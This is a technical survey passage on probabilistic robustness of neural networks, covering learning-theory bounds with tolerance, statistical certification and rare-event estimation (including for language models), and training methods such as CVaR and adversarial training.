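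The last step concerns a single hypothesis, so it needs few examples, however large the class is. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and half of δ is set aside for this step, 738 examples are enough by Hoeffding's inequality.

The hypothesis h may still have a low strict loss on the training data and a high strict loss on new inputs. Nothing in the table rules this out, and the argument shows only that h's lenient loss on new inputs is low. The middle loss is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

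Raman and colleagues point out that margin theory already included a special case, which compares the learner's ordinary error with the error of a rival that also loses credit for correct answers too close to the boundary.

### A gap between two tolerances

To apply the lemma to the two thresholds, Raman and colleagues need a Lipschitz loss that fits between them. They use a ramp that starts at ρ* and ends at ρ:

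middle loss = (p − ρ*)/(ρ − ρ*), cut off below at 0 and above at 1.

With ρ* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the three losses are:

| Failure probability p | Lenient loss (threshold at 0.2) | Middle loss (ramp) | Strict loss (threshold at 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ramp's Lipschitz constant in the margin is 1/(2(ρ − ρ*)), which is 5 here. This leads to Theorem 9. For every class of finite VC dimension, a proper learner that minimises the threshold loss at ρ* on the training data has a threshold risk at ρ within ε of the best threshold risk at ρ*. It needs a number of examples of order

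(VC/(ρ − ρ*)² · ln(1/((ρ − ρ*)ε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Halving the gap between the tolerances multiplies this number by slightly more than four.

In the class where proper learners fail at ρ = 0.1, the hypotheses have failure probabilities of 0.10 and 0.15. Both are below 0.2, so when the loss is measured at that tolerance, the learner can return any of the four hypotheses in the two-centre example and have a lenient loss of zero.

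The theorem also covers a cutoff of 0.12, even though that cutoff still separates 0.10 from 0.15. A private region now matters only if its measure is above 0.02, and at most 44 such regions fit into the 90% of each ball that the shared region leaves free. The construction needs 2^(m−1) of them around each of m centres, so it now works for at most six centres, whereas before there was no limit.

However, the guarantee is useful only if some hypothesis in the class has low risk under the stricter standard. Suppose someone wants a guarantee at ρ = 0.1 for this class and sets ρ* to 0.05. Every hypothesis fails on at least 10% of draws at every centre, so the lowest risk under the stricter standard is 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound.

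A learner who knows μ could also minimise the ramp itself. By the earlier theorem on Lipschitz losses, its ramp risk would be within ε of the lowest in the class, which is never above the lowest strict risk, so the same guarantee follows. The advantage of not computing the ramp becomes clear when the learner does not know μ.

### Sampling from an unknown distribution

An engineer may know that a camera can shift an image by up to five pixels, but not how often each shift occurs. In Theorem 10, the strict loss is the worst-case loss, which depends on G but not on μ. The lenient loss is again the threshold loss at ρ, and the loss in between is the ordinary ramp loss, p/ρ capped at 1. The learner doesn't need to compute this ramp loss, which would require knowing μ.

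The theorem states that if a proper learner minimises the worst-case loss on the training data, then for any fixed μ over G, its threshold risk is at most the lowest worst-case risk in the class plus ε. The number of examples is of order

(VC/ρ² · ln(1/(ρε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

With VC = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first term is about 460,000 examples at ρ = 0.1 and 2.1 million at ρ = 0.05. Raman and colleagues also suggest solving the formula for ρ to find the tolerance that a given dataset can support. With 50,000 examples and the same VC and ε, the tolerance is ρ = 0.27.

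Even on classes where minimising the worst-case training loss fails against a searching adversary, it gives some protection against one that samples from a fixed μ, because the sampler seldom hits any remaining failures. Montasser treats adversarial training as a heuristic for this minimisation, but the theorem assumes an exact minimum, which an optimiser may not reach if it misses harmful perturbations of the training inputs.

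A guarantee for any fixed μ need not hold for all μ at once. One example has 30 centres and a hypothesis for each set of ten of them, which makes about 30 million hypotheses. Each hypothesis has its own shift and errs only when the adversary applies exactly that shift to one of its ten centres.

A distribution chosen in advance can give more than a tenth of its probability to at most nine shifts, so at ρ = 0.1 it can make at most nine of the 30 million hypotheses exceed the tolerance. An adversary who sees the trained classifier first can put all of μ on that classifier's own shift, and the classifier then always fails at all ten of its centres. The earlier argument about unseen centres shows that if the data come from 20 of the 30 centres and the learner has seen ten examples, these failures cover at least a quarter of the data on average.

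The learner can guard against every distribution in a finite list of K by replacing δ with δ/K in the formula, which adds only about ln(K)/ε² examples. For 1,000 distributions and ε = 0.1, that is about 700 more examples.

The comparison with the best worst-case risk is a bigger limitation, since that risk may itself be high. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions, the lowest worst-case risk was 15.9%, so Theorem 10 would guarantee a threshold risk of at most 15.9% plus ε. The classifier that attains this minimum has a threshold risk of only 2.5% at ρ = 0.01. The theorem cannot guarantee this lower figure because it has to hold for every μ, including one that always draws the same harmful shift.

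### Slack in the perturbation set

Giving the learner an advantage in the size of the perturbations may also make even a searching adversary manageable. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) compare the learner's worst-case risk under perturbations of length at most r with the best worst-case risk at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. They call γ the tolerance, but "slack" avoids confusion with ρ. They allow it because nobody knows exactly how small a perturbation must be to leave the correct label unchanged, so a target at exactly r is somewhat arbitrary.

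Their simplest learner replaces each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around it and runs an ordinary learner on the result. To label a new input z, it takes a majority vote of the trained classifier's labels over the ball of radius γr around z.

The vote turns protection against sampled perturbations into protection against the worst one. In two dimensions with γ = 0.1, the small disc has 1/121 of the area of the large one. If the vote is wrong at some point within r of x, the trained classifier must be wrong on at least half of the small disc around that point. This disc lies inside the large disc around x, so the classifier's failure probability at x is at least 1/242. If the failure probability is lower than that, no perturbation of length up to r can make the vote wrong.

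In d dimensions, the small ball fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^d of the large one's volume, so the failure probability has to be exponentially small in d. With γ = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, this multiplies the number of examples by about 26 billion. The proof also assumes that some hypothesis has a worst-case loss of zero at the larger radius.

This method needs the slack. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, with opposite labels, the hypotheses are thresholds on the line, and the adversary can move an input by any distance less than 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 resists every perturbation, and a learner that trains on random points has probability zero of finding it. With 10% slack, the two ranges overlap and every threshold has a worst-case risk of at least 0.5 at the larger radius, so the learner no longer has to match a threshold with zero risk.

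Ashtiani and colleagues remove the exponential factor with boosting, which trains a series of hypotheses, each concentrating on points that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by majority vote. The vote's error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so reaching an error of one in 26 billion takes a number of rounds proportional to the natural logarithm of 26 billion, about 24. A final smoothing step turns this small error into robustness at radius r. This learner also works when no hypothesis is perfect, but it is improper and much more complicated.

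### When the learner can be proper

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, instead minimise the worst-case training loss over slightly enlarged perturbation sets, which may have any shape. This learner is proper, but it needs the class to be "regular", meaning that for each hypothesis, every point lies in some ball of a given radius on which that hypothesis assigns a single label. They also proved that without slack, proper learning can fail even for bounded linear classifiers. The earlier result for linear classifiers still holds because it was about perturbation sets that are Euclidean balls.

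In Theorem 11, Raman and colleagues shrink the set of perturbations on which the learner is tested, instead of enlarging the set for the classifier it is compared with. The learner minimises the worst-case training loss over G and is compared with the best classifier against G, but it is tested only on a smaller set G′ inside G. The theorem requires G′ to be "r-nice", where r is now a distance between perturbations. For every input, hypothesis and perturbation g in G′, there must be a ball of radius r in G that contains g and in which every perturbation leaves the hypothesis giving the input the same label.

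Under this condition, if a hypothesis errs under some perturbation in G′, it also errs under every perturbation in some ball within G. A finite set of N perturbations, spaced closely enough, contains at least one member of every such ball. The worst-case loss over these N perturbations therefore lies between the worst-case losses over G′ and G. It is also well behaved because N is finite, so the sandwich lemma applies.

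Linear classifiers meet the condition when G′ is a ball of radius r and G is a ball of radius 3r. Any point on one side of a flat boundary lies in a ball of radius r entirely on that side, because the ball's centre can be moved away from the boundary. A standard covering bound gives N ≤ 7^d. For ten-dimensional inputs and boundaries through the origin, the VC dimension is 10, and the first term of the sample size is about 19,000 at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

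Some such condition is necessary. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, however much slack it is allowed, up to a limit chosen in advance. This holds even when the perturbation sets are balls. They assign a different prime to each hypothesis. A hypothesis with the prime 2 errs at distances r/2, r/4, r/8 and so on from each centre where it fails, and one with the prime 3 errs at r/3, r/9, r/27 and so on. Powers of different primes never coincide, so no two hypotheses err at the same point. But each one errs arbitrarily close to its centres, so judging the learner at a smaller radius makes no difference.

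Theorem 10 still applies to this class because it requires only a finite VC dimension. Having the adversary sample perturbations therefore makes proper learning possible for this class, whereas using a smaller radius does not.

Ashtiani and colleagues get around their own impossibility result by changing the classifier slightly after training. Their learner minimises the worst-case training loss at radius (1 + γ)r, then takes a majority vote over a ball of radius γr around each new input, so that isolated errors don't affect the prediction. They call the learner "almost proper" because its output is a smoothed version of a single hypothesis in the class. The sample size grows with the logarithm of (1 + 1/γ)^d, rather than with (1 + 1/γ)^d itself, because the learner trains against every perturbation in the larger ball instead of one random draw.

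If no hypothesis has zero loss at the larger radius, the learner uses a grid in which every point of the space is within γr of a grid point. It chooses the hypothesis that minimises the worst-case loss over the grid points within (1 + γ)r of each training input. It then classifies each new input by rounding it to the nearest grid point and using the hypothesis's label there. If this rounded classifier errs at a point within r of a training input x, the hypothesis errs at a grid point within (1 + γ)r of x, and that error is included in the training loss.

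The table lists what each learner requires and the order of its sample size, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions is d. In the result from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, γ is a distance and D is the diameter of the largest perturbation set.

| Learner | Requirement | Proper? | Sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise and vote (Ashtiani and colleagues, 2023) | Some hypothesis has zero loss at the larger radius | No | (VC + ln(1/δ)) · (1 + 1/γ)^d/ε |
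| Boosting and vote (same paper) | None beyond finite VC dimension | No | (VC · d · ln(1 + 1/γ) + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Enlarged sets (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Regular class | Yes | VC · d · ln(D/(γδ))/ε² |
| Theorem 11 (Raman and colleagues) | G′ is r-nice | Yes | (VC · ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Worst-case training and vote (Ashtiani and colleagues, 2025) | Some hypothesis has zero loss at the larger radius | Almost | (VC · (ln VC + d · ln(1 + 1/γ)) + ln(1/δ))/ε |
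| Grid (same paper) | None beyond finite VC dimension | Almost | (VC · d · (ln(1 + 1/γ) + ln d) + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

Ashtiani and colleagues also connect slack with smoothed analysis. In their setting, an adversary picks the worst point within r of the input, and random noise then moves that point by up to γr. Because the noise comes after the search, an isolated error is of no use to this adversary.

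For an improper learner, slack no longer reduces the number of examples needed, because the sample size of Montasser's bagging learner does not depend on the input dimension even without slack. If some hypothesis has a worst-case loss of zero, the VC dimension is 10, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, the main term in bagging's sample size is 100, compared with about 740,000 for worst-case training followed by a vote. But bagging needs many training runs, whereas the learner with slack trains once.

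## How is sampled failure measured in a trained model?

The theorems so far bound the risk of whatever classifier a learner picks from its class. Someone with a trained network wants to measure quantities for that particular network, such as the sampled failure probability p of one input or the share of inputs for which p exceeds the tolerance ρ. The simplest method is to draw perturbations from μ, run the network on each perturbed input and count the errors.

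### Counting errors

If the draws are independent, the number of errors in n draws has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses this distribution without approximating it. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of p at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would occur with probability 5%. After n draws without an error, it solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If 100 draws produce no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error probability p is at most 2.95%. Certifying a tolerance of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 draws without an error, and certifying one in a million takes about 3 million. If one error occurs, certifying 1% takes 473 draws, and if two occur, it takes 628.

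The tester must choose the number of draws, n, before testing. Suppose the true failure rate p is exactly 1%, and a tester certifies that it is below 1% if 299 draws produce no errors. If they produce one error, the tester continues to 473 draws and issues the certificate if there are no more. The chance of a wrong certificate is then 7.6%, although either test alone would keep it below 5%.

An input can also fail the test even though its p is low enough for a certificate. If p is 0.5%, 299 draws contain no errors only 22% of the time. With 2,000 draws, the test can allow up to 12 errors, and the same input passes 79% of the time.

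In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed how many episodes this can take for agents that act in a simulator. After training on 300,000 episodes, an agent controlling a simulated human body fell about once in 110,000. Certifying a rate that low takes about 330,000 episodes without a fall, which is more than the agent was trained on. They reduced the number of episodes needed by training a second network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. They then tested more often where this network predicted failure, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven testing.

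### Testing many inputs

Certifying each image in a test set at 95% confidence does not give 95% confidence that all the certificates are correct. If 1,000 images have failure probabilities just over 1%, about 50 will wrongly pass the 299-draw test. To be 95% sure that none of 10,000 certificates is wrong, a tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 10,000 and test each image at 99.9995% confidence. This takes 1,215 draws per image, about four times as many, because the number of draws grows only logarithmically as the permitted chance of error shrinks.

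A tester who only wants the share of images over the tolerance does not need this correction. If that share is b, at most 5% of those images pass on average, so the expected pass rate is at most 1 − 0.95b. A pass rate of 90% therefore puts b at no more than about 10.5%, plus a small allowance for chance. Counting an image as robust whenever its observed error rate is at most 1% is much less reliable, because with 100 draws an image with p = 2% passes 40% of the time.

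Estimating the average of p over a test set takes even less computation. Wang and colleagues found that one draw per image is often enough, because the errors in the individual estimates cancel and a few fragile images account for most of the average. With 10,000 images and an average of 2.4%, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points. But one draw per image can't show whether the failures are spread evenly or come from a few images.

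### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the μ the tester drew from. As the flat-boundary example showed, an image that rarely fails under uniform noise can fail on about half the draws from another μ.

It also applies only to the tested inputs. If these are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in use, the tester can infer what share of future inputs is within the tolerance, but not which ones.

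Finally, the draws must be random and independent of the network. A developer who knows the random seed in advance can train the network on the perturbations that the tester will use. Choosing among seeds after seeing the results also biases the test. An input with p = 2% produces no errors in 299 draws in only 0.24% of runs, but someone who tries 100 seeds has a 21% chance of finding at least one such run to report.

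### Above or below a threshold

Often the user only needs to know whether p is below some threshold θ. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool that checks this. With probability at least 1 − δ, it answers "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η. If p is between θ and θ + η, it may give either answer.

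PROVERO first checks whether p is far from θ, which takes few draws, then halves the distance until a check succeeds. It splits δ equally among the checks, the same correction as for many images. With θ = 10%, η = 0.1%, δ = 1% and a true p of 30%, it needs 4,246 draws, which Baluta and colleagues compare with 55 million for estimating p to the required precision.

That baseline is loose, since an ordinary binomial test with a fixed sample size would need about 2 million draws. Such a test can also need fewer draws than PROVERO. It needs about 33,000 to separate a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with the same δ, while PROVERO used about 658,000 on average for VGG16, an image classifier.

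Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO, which samples perturbations, on 38 networks with up to 50 million hidden units. It answered within the time limit in more than 95% of cases on the smaller networks and 98% on the larger ones. ERAN, a tool that tries to prove that no perturbation causes an error, timed out on all the larger networks.

They also measured the largest radius at which PROVERO certified a failure probability below 0.1% for each of 25 images per network. This radius correlated strongly with the size of the smallest harmful perturbation that gradient-based search could find (0.86 and 0.84 on average for two search methods). The correlation is consistent with a nearly flat boundary, where the two distances are roughly proportional. A tester can therefore use random draws to rank images by their distance from an error, but the correlation does not give that distance, which may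 be many times smaller than the certified radius.

### Multilevel splitting

Direct sampling is too slow when p is very small. Estimating a p of one in a million with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million draws. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951.

It needs a margin that shows how close a perturbed input is to causing an error. Webb and colleagues use the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class, minus the score of the right class, so the margin is positive when the network errs. (This is not the robust margin, 1 − 2p.) The algorithm then works as follows:

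1. Draw N perturbations from μ and compute their margins.
2. Set a level that the highest 10% of the margins reach, and discard the other perturbations.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its margin below the level. After enough steps, the copies are distributed like draws from μ that happen to reach the level.
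5. Return to step 2 with the new margins, and stop when the level reaches 0.

The estimate of p is the product of the shares that survived each stage. If the noise is Gaussian and a flat boundary lies 4.75 standard deviations from the input, the margin, in standard deviations, is how far the noise moves the input towards the boundary, minus 4.75.

| Stage | Level | Share that reaches it | Estimate so far |
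| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3.47 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −2.43 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −1.66 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −1.03 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.49 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

No stage has to measure a probability below one in ten. With N = 10,000, each share has a relative error of about 3%, and their product has a relative error of about 7% if the stages are independent. If each copy takes 1,000 steps, the algorithm runs the network about 50 million times, compared with 185 million for direct sampling at the same accuracy. The difference grows quickly as p falls. At p = 10⁻¹², splitting needs about 110 million runs and direct sampling needs more than 90 trillion.

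If no perturbation causes an error, the level never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a cutoff, P_min, and return 0.

Splitting was first tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could be violated and the rest could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, taking about three seconds per property. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations. On image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for direct sampling to find them.

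Webb and colleagues also tracked the failure probability of a small handwritten-digit network while they trained it to resist every perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel. The probability fell during training under random noise of radius 0.2, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. They set P_min to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in this experiment, far below any probability that direct sampling could check.

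The weak point is step 4. The estimate is unbiased if the copies are fresh draws from the region above the level, but after too few steps they are still close to the perturbations they came from. Suppose errors occur in two places: a region with probability 10⁻⁶ that the margin rises steadily towards, and an isolated pocket with probability 10⁻⁵ that it doesn't rise towards. About 90% of runs with N = 10,000 never draw a perturbation from the pocket and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, when the true value is 11 times as high. Because these runs give similar estimates, repeating the estimate a few times may not expose the mistake.

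Webb and colleagues also warn that errors can have a probability below P_min, or exactly zero. The method then returns 0, although an adversary that searches might still find those errors.

### Faster splitting

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a yes-or-no test that keeps as few as two samples. Each stage discards the sample with the lower margin and draws a new one above that margin, which lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by 1/2 on average. After 64 stages the logarithm has fallen by 32 on average, to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. The probability is then below 10⁻¹⁰ with 99% chance, so if neither sample has caused an error, the test certifies that p is below 10⁻¹⁰. At 40 steps per stage, this takes about 2,600 runs of the network, whereas direct sampling would need 46 billion.

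With the limit set to 10⁻¹⁵, the test certified 81 of 100 ImageNet photographs for a ResNet50 under uniform noise of 0.02 per pixel, using about 1,500 runs for each. Tit and colleagues also applied it to 225 cases from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. In nine of these, the test certified the network but an exact verifier did not. They count these nine certificates as false and say that the limit was not low enough. If they are right, perturbations that cause failure exist in those cases, but a random sample would hit one with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

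The 99% confidence level assumes that each new sample is independent of the old ones, which is true only in the limit of infinitely many steps. The ImageNet test used 20 steps, which may be too few. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023), a later paper by the same group, found that using few random steps of the same kind made estimates of the failure probability too low, an error that produces false certificates.

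The 2023 method takes steps that follow the gradient of the margin, so the samples spread through the relevant region faster. It also replaces the hard levels with weights that gradually favour higher margins, because gradient-based steps need a smooth target. On a network for handwritten digits, it matched the reference value after 10 steps per stage, while Webb and colleagues' algorithm needed at least 500. On a ResNet18 for ImageNet, the older algorithm returned 0 even with large settings, although the new one found a positive failure probability. (The reference value for the digits came from a long run of the new method itself, but the other methods approached it as they took more steps.)

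In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed the margin instead. They train an encoder to separate known failures from normal inputs, then score each new input by its closeness to the failures. On handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of splitting with a hand-designed score. They also prove a bound that holds even if the tester stops early, provided the estimate at each level is not biased upwards. At 95% confidence, it guarantees that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This limits overestimation, but a safety certificate needs an upper bound on the true probability.

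### Bounding the probability without sampling

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a bound from the network's weights. Existing verifiers can find a linear function A·x + d that never exceeds the right class's score minus a given wrong class's score, for any input within ε of the original in every pixel. Let m be the value of this function at the original input. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

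P(the wrong class wins) ≤ exp(−m²/(2ε²‖A‖₂²)),

where ‖A‖₂ is the Euclidean length of A. With ten classes, one adds up nine such bounds. There are no random draws, so the bound holds with certainty and not just with 95% confidence.

To rule out every perturbation, m must exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights in A. For an image with 784 pixels and equal weights, that is 28ε‖A‖₂, about 6.5 times the 4.3ε‖A‖₂ needed for a failure probability of 0.01%. The measured certified radius increased by only 76% for a two-layer network on handwritten digits and 11% for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. The linear function has to hold over the whole box of perturbations, and it becomes looser as the box grows, especially in deep networks, which offsets most of the advantage.

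### Generative and language models

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveyed 15 papers on estimating failure under random perturbations and found that nearly all of them dealt with image classifiers and that there was no benchmark for comparing estimators. Generative models can give different outputs for the same prompt, so a changed output is not necessarily a failure. The one text-to-image study in the survey compares images generated from the original prompt with images generated from copies of the prompt with randomly altered characters. It tests whether the two sets of images differ, and stops sampling as soon as there is enough evidence.

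*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to text. One case study prefixed a prompt with different roles and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. The shift depended on the role in larger models but not in smaller ones. The paper concludes that smaller models are less robust, but their answers also varied more in general, which makes any shift harder to detect.

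Two papers measure the effect of rewording prompts. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) covers 132,000 variations and finds that prompts with better average performance are also more stable under changes of style. Some of this may be because a success rate close to 100% has little room to vary. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning shift the average output of the model's components in a consistent direction. Correcting for this shift recovered much of the lost performance without retraining and increased the share of examples that could be certified.

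Researchers have begun to adapt splitting to rare outputs. Small random steps are difficult in text, because changing one word can have a large effect. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore take the steps among the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a word. They estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's first choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Here μ is a distribution over whole inputs, not over changes to one input.

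The tests used models with one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on that fit.

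In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample answers from the unmodified model and regularly shift computation towards the partly written ones that seem most likely to lead to a rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives, on large modern models as well as small ones.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. It estimates the probability that each query produces some unwanted behaviour, then measures how fast the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. For example, the growth from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% predicts the top 0.001%. When 900 queries were used to forecast risk for 90,000, 86% of the predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecast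 assumes that the trend continues, so it can fail if the deployment includes a kind of query missing from the test. A kind that makes up one query in 10,000 has a 91% chance of being absent from the 900, but would appear about nine times in the 90,000.

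## How should a network be trained against sampled perturbations?

A network learns through many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The threshold loss gives no such direction because a tiny change in the weights almost never moves an input's failure probability p across the tolerance ρ, which makes the slope of the loss zero nearly everywhere. Counting errors over a finite number of draws has the same problem, because the count changes only in jumps. Practical methods therefore replace the 0–1 loss with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. They differ mainly in which perturbations they train on.

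### Noise training

Noise training draws one perturbation from μ for each training image, applies it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the result. Each pass through the data uses new draws, so after 100 passes the network has trained on 100 versions of each image. This takes almost no extra time. *PRBench* measured three seconds per pass for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the same as for ordinary training.

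The method minimises the average cross-entropy over draws, which also limits p, the probability that the network misclassifies an image under a random draw. When the network misclassifies, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average cross-entropy for an image is therefore at least 0.69p. If that average is 0.05, p is at most 7.2%.

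The drawback is that training seldom samples the perturbations that cause rare failures. If the network fails on 2% of the draws for an image, it is trained on a harmful perturbation of that image about twice in 100 passes.

### Training on the worst share of draws

Robey and colleagues give the harmful draws more weight. Their algorithm minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of draws. With 1,000 equally likely shifts and ρ = 0.01, CVaR is the mean of the ten largest losses. The ρ-essential supremum is the eleventh largest, so it is never larger than CVaR. (Some papers label CVaR by the share of draws below the tail, so that a tail of 1% has level 0.99. Here ρ is always the size of the tail.)

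One could compute CVaR by sorting the losses, but a formula from finance avoids this:

CVaR = min over α of [α + (1/ρ) · E[max(ℓ − α, 0)]].

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and ten draws give eight losses of 0.2, one of 2 and one of 3. The expression in brackets is 3.3 at α = 0 and 3 at α = 3. At any α from 0.2 to 2, it takes its lowest value, 2.5, which is the mean of the two largest losses.

For the 0–1 loss, CVaR is the same as the ramp loss. When α is between 0 and 1, only errors exceed it, each by 1 − α, so the expression becomes

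α + p(1 − α)/ρ.

This is a straight line in α, equal to p/ρ at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1, and values of α outside that range only increase it. Its minimum is therefore the smaller of p/ρ and 1. The learning guarantee for the ramp loss applies to CVaR with the 0–1 loss, but not directly to the cross-entropy version that the algorithm minimises.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and give each one its own level α.
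2. Draw M perturbations of each image and compute the M losses.
3. Find the share s of these losses that are at or above α. The slope of the formula in α is 1 − s/ρ, so raise α if s is larger than ρ and lower it if s is smaller.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with new draws.
5. Keep each α fixed and change the network's weights to reduce the average of max(ℓ − α, 0)/ρ. Only draws with a loss above α have any effect.

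Finding α is a convex problem for any network, whereas the search for the worst perturbation can get stuck in local optima. Robey and colleagues used M = 20 draws because more draws gave more robustness. Repeating the inner steps more than ten times made little difference.

Small tolerances are difficult with so few draws, since the worst 1% of 20 draws is a fifth of a draw. Robey and colleagues updated α with a step size of 1. If this is taken literally, with ρ = 0.01 and α starting below all 20 losses, α rises by 99 in the first step and then falls by at most 1 per step. After ten steps it is still far above any ordinary loss, so the image has no effect on the weights. Their code may scale these steps differently, but they mention unstable training at small ρ.

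They also tried values of ρ up to 4 and were surprised that larger values tended to make more images robust. A "worst share" above 1 has no meaning, but in the algorithm it makes the slope 1 − s/ρ always positive, so α keeps falling until it is below every loss. From then on all the draws count equally, and the algorithm is noise training with 20 draws per image and a smaller step size.

### The 2022 experiments

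Robey and colleagues compared their method with several others using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise was uniform and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 0.03). Their main measure was ProbAcc(ρ), the share of test images with a failure probability of at most ρ, which they estimated from 100 noise draws per image.

The standard adversarial training in the comparison uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes each training image in ten steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, without leaving the permitted range. The network then trains on the changed image.

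| Training method | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under random noise | Accuracy under PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 89.95% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
| L^q norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| PGD adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
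| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training had the highest ProbAcc(0.01) and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on unperturbed images. Robey and colleagues say it led all the other methods by more than six points. It led PGD by 6.2 points, but it led another form of adversarial training, which reached 82.90%, by only 5.65. CVaR training gives almost no protection against an adversary that searches for the worst perturbation.

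CVaR training's lead was smaller on the other two datasets. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), it reached 91.74% and noise training 89.92%. On handwritten digits (MNIST), it reached 98.54% and PGD training 98.34%. PGD training also kept 94.45% accuracy under attack on the digits, compared with 26.03% for CVaR training, so an engineer could use PGD training there to get both kinds of robustness and give up only 0.2 percentage points.

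The table contains one odd result. Noise training did no better than ordinary training, even on the noise it trained on.

### Looking for the widest error region

PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, whether it is one of many harmful perturbations or an isolated one. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes AT-PR, a method that looks for large groups of errors. Zhao describes the difference as looking for the widest peak in the loss instead of the tallest.

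For a training input x, AT-PR looks for the perturbation δ with the largest radius k such that every input within k of x + δ is misclassified. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so the method runs PGD from several starting points, explores how far the errors extend around each result, and trains on the one with the widest error region. *PRBench* used five candidates per image. Correcting the network at the centre of a wide region should also correct many of the errors around it, which lowers p.

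But the most probable error region does not always contain the widest ball of errors. Suppose the errors in two dimensions form a strip 10 units long and 1 unit wide, and a separate disc of radius 1. The strip has an area of 10, but the largest disc that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.5. The separate disc has an area of about 3.1. AT-PR would train on that disc, although uniform noise lands in the strip about three times as often.

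Zhang and colleagues report that AT-PR works more consistently across inputs and has a smaller trade-off in generalisation.

### Does adversarial training make these methods unnecessary?

*PRBench* compared 13 training methods across 229 models, seven datasets and ten network architectures. Its main conclusion is that adversarial training also improves robustness to random noise, usually by more than the methods designed for that purpose. It cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

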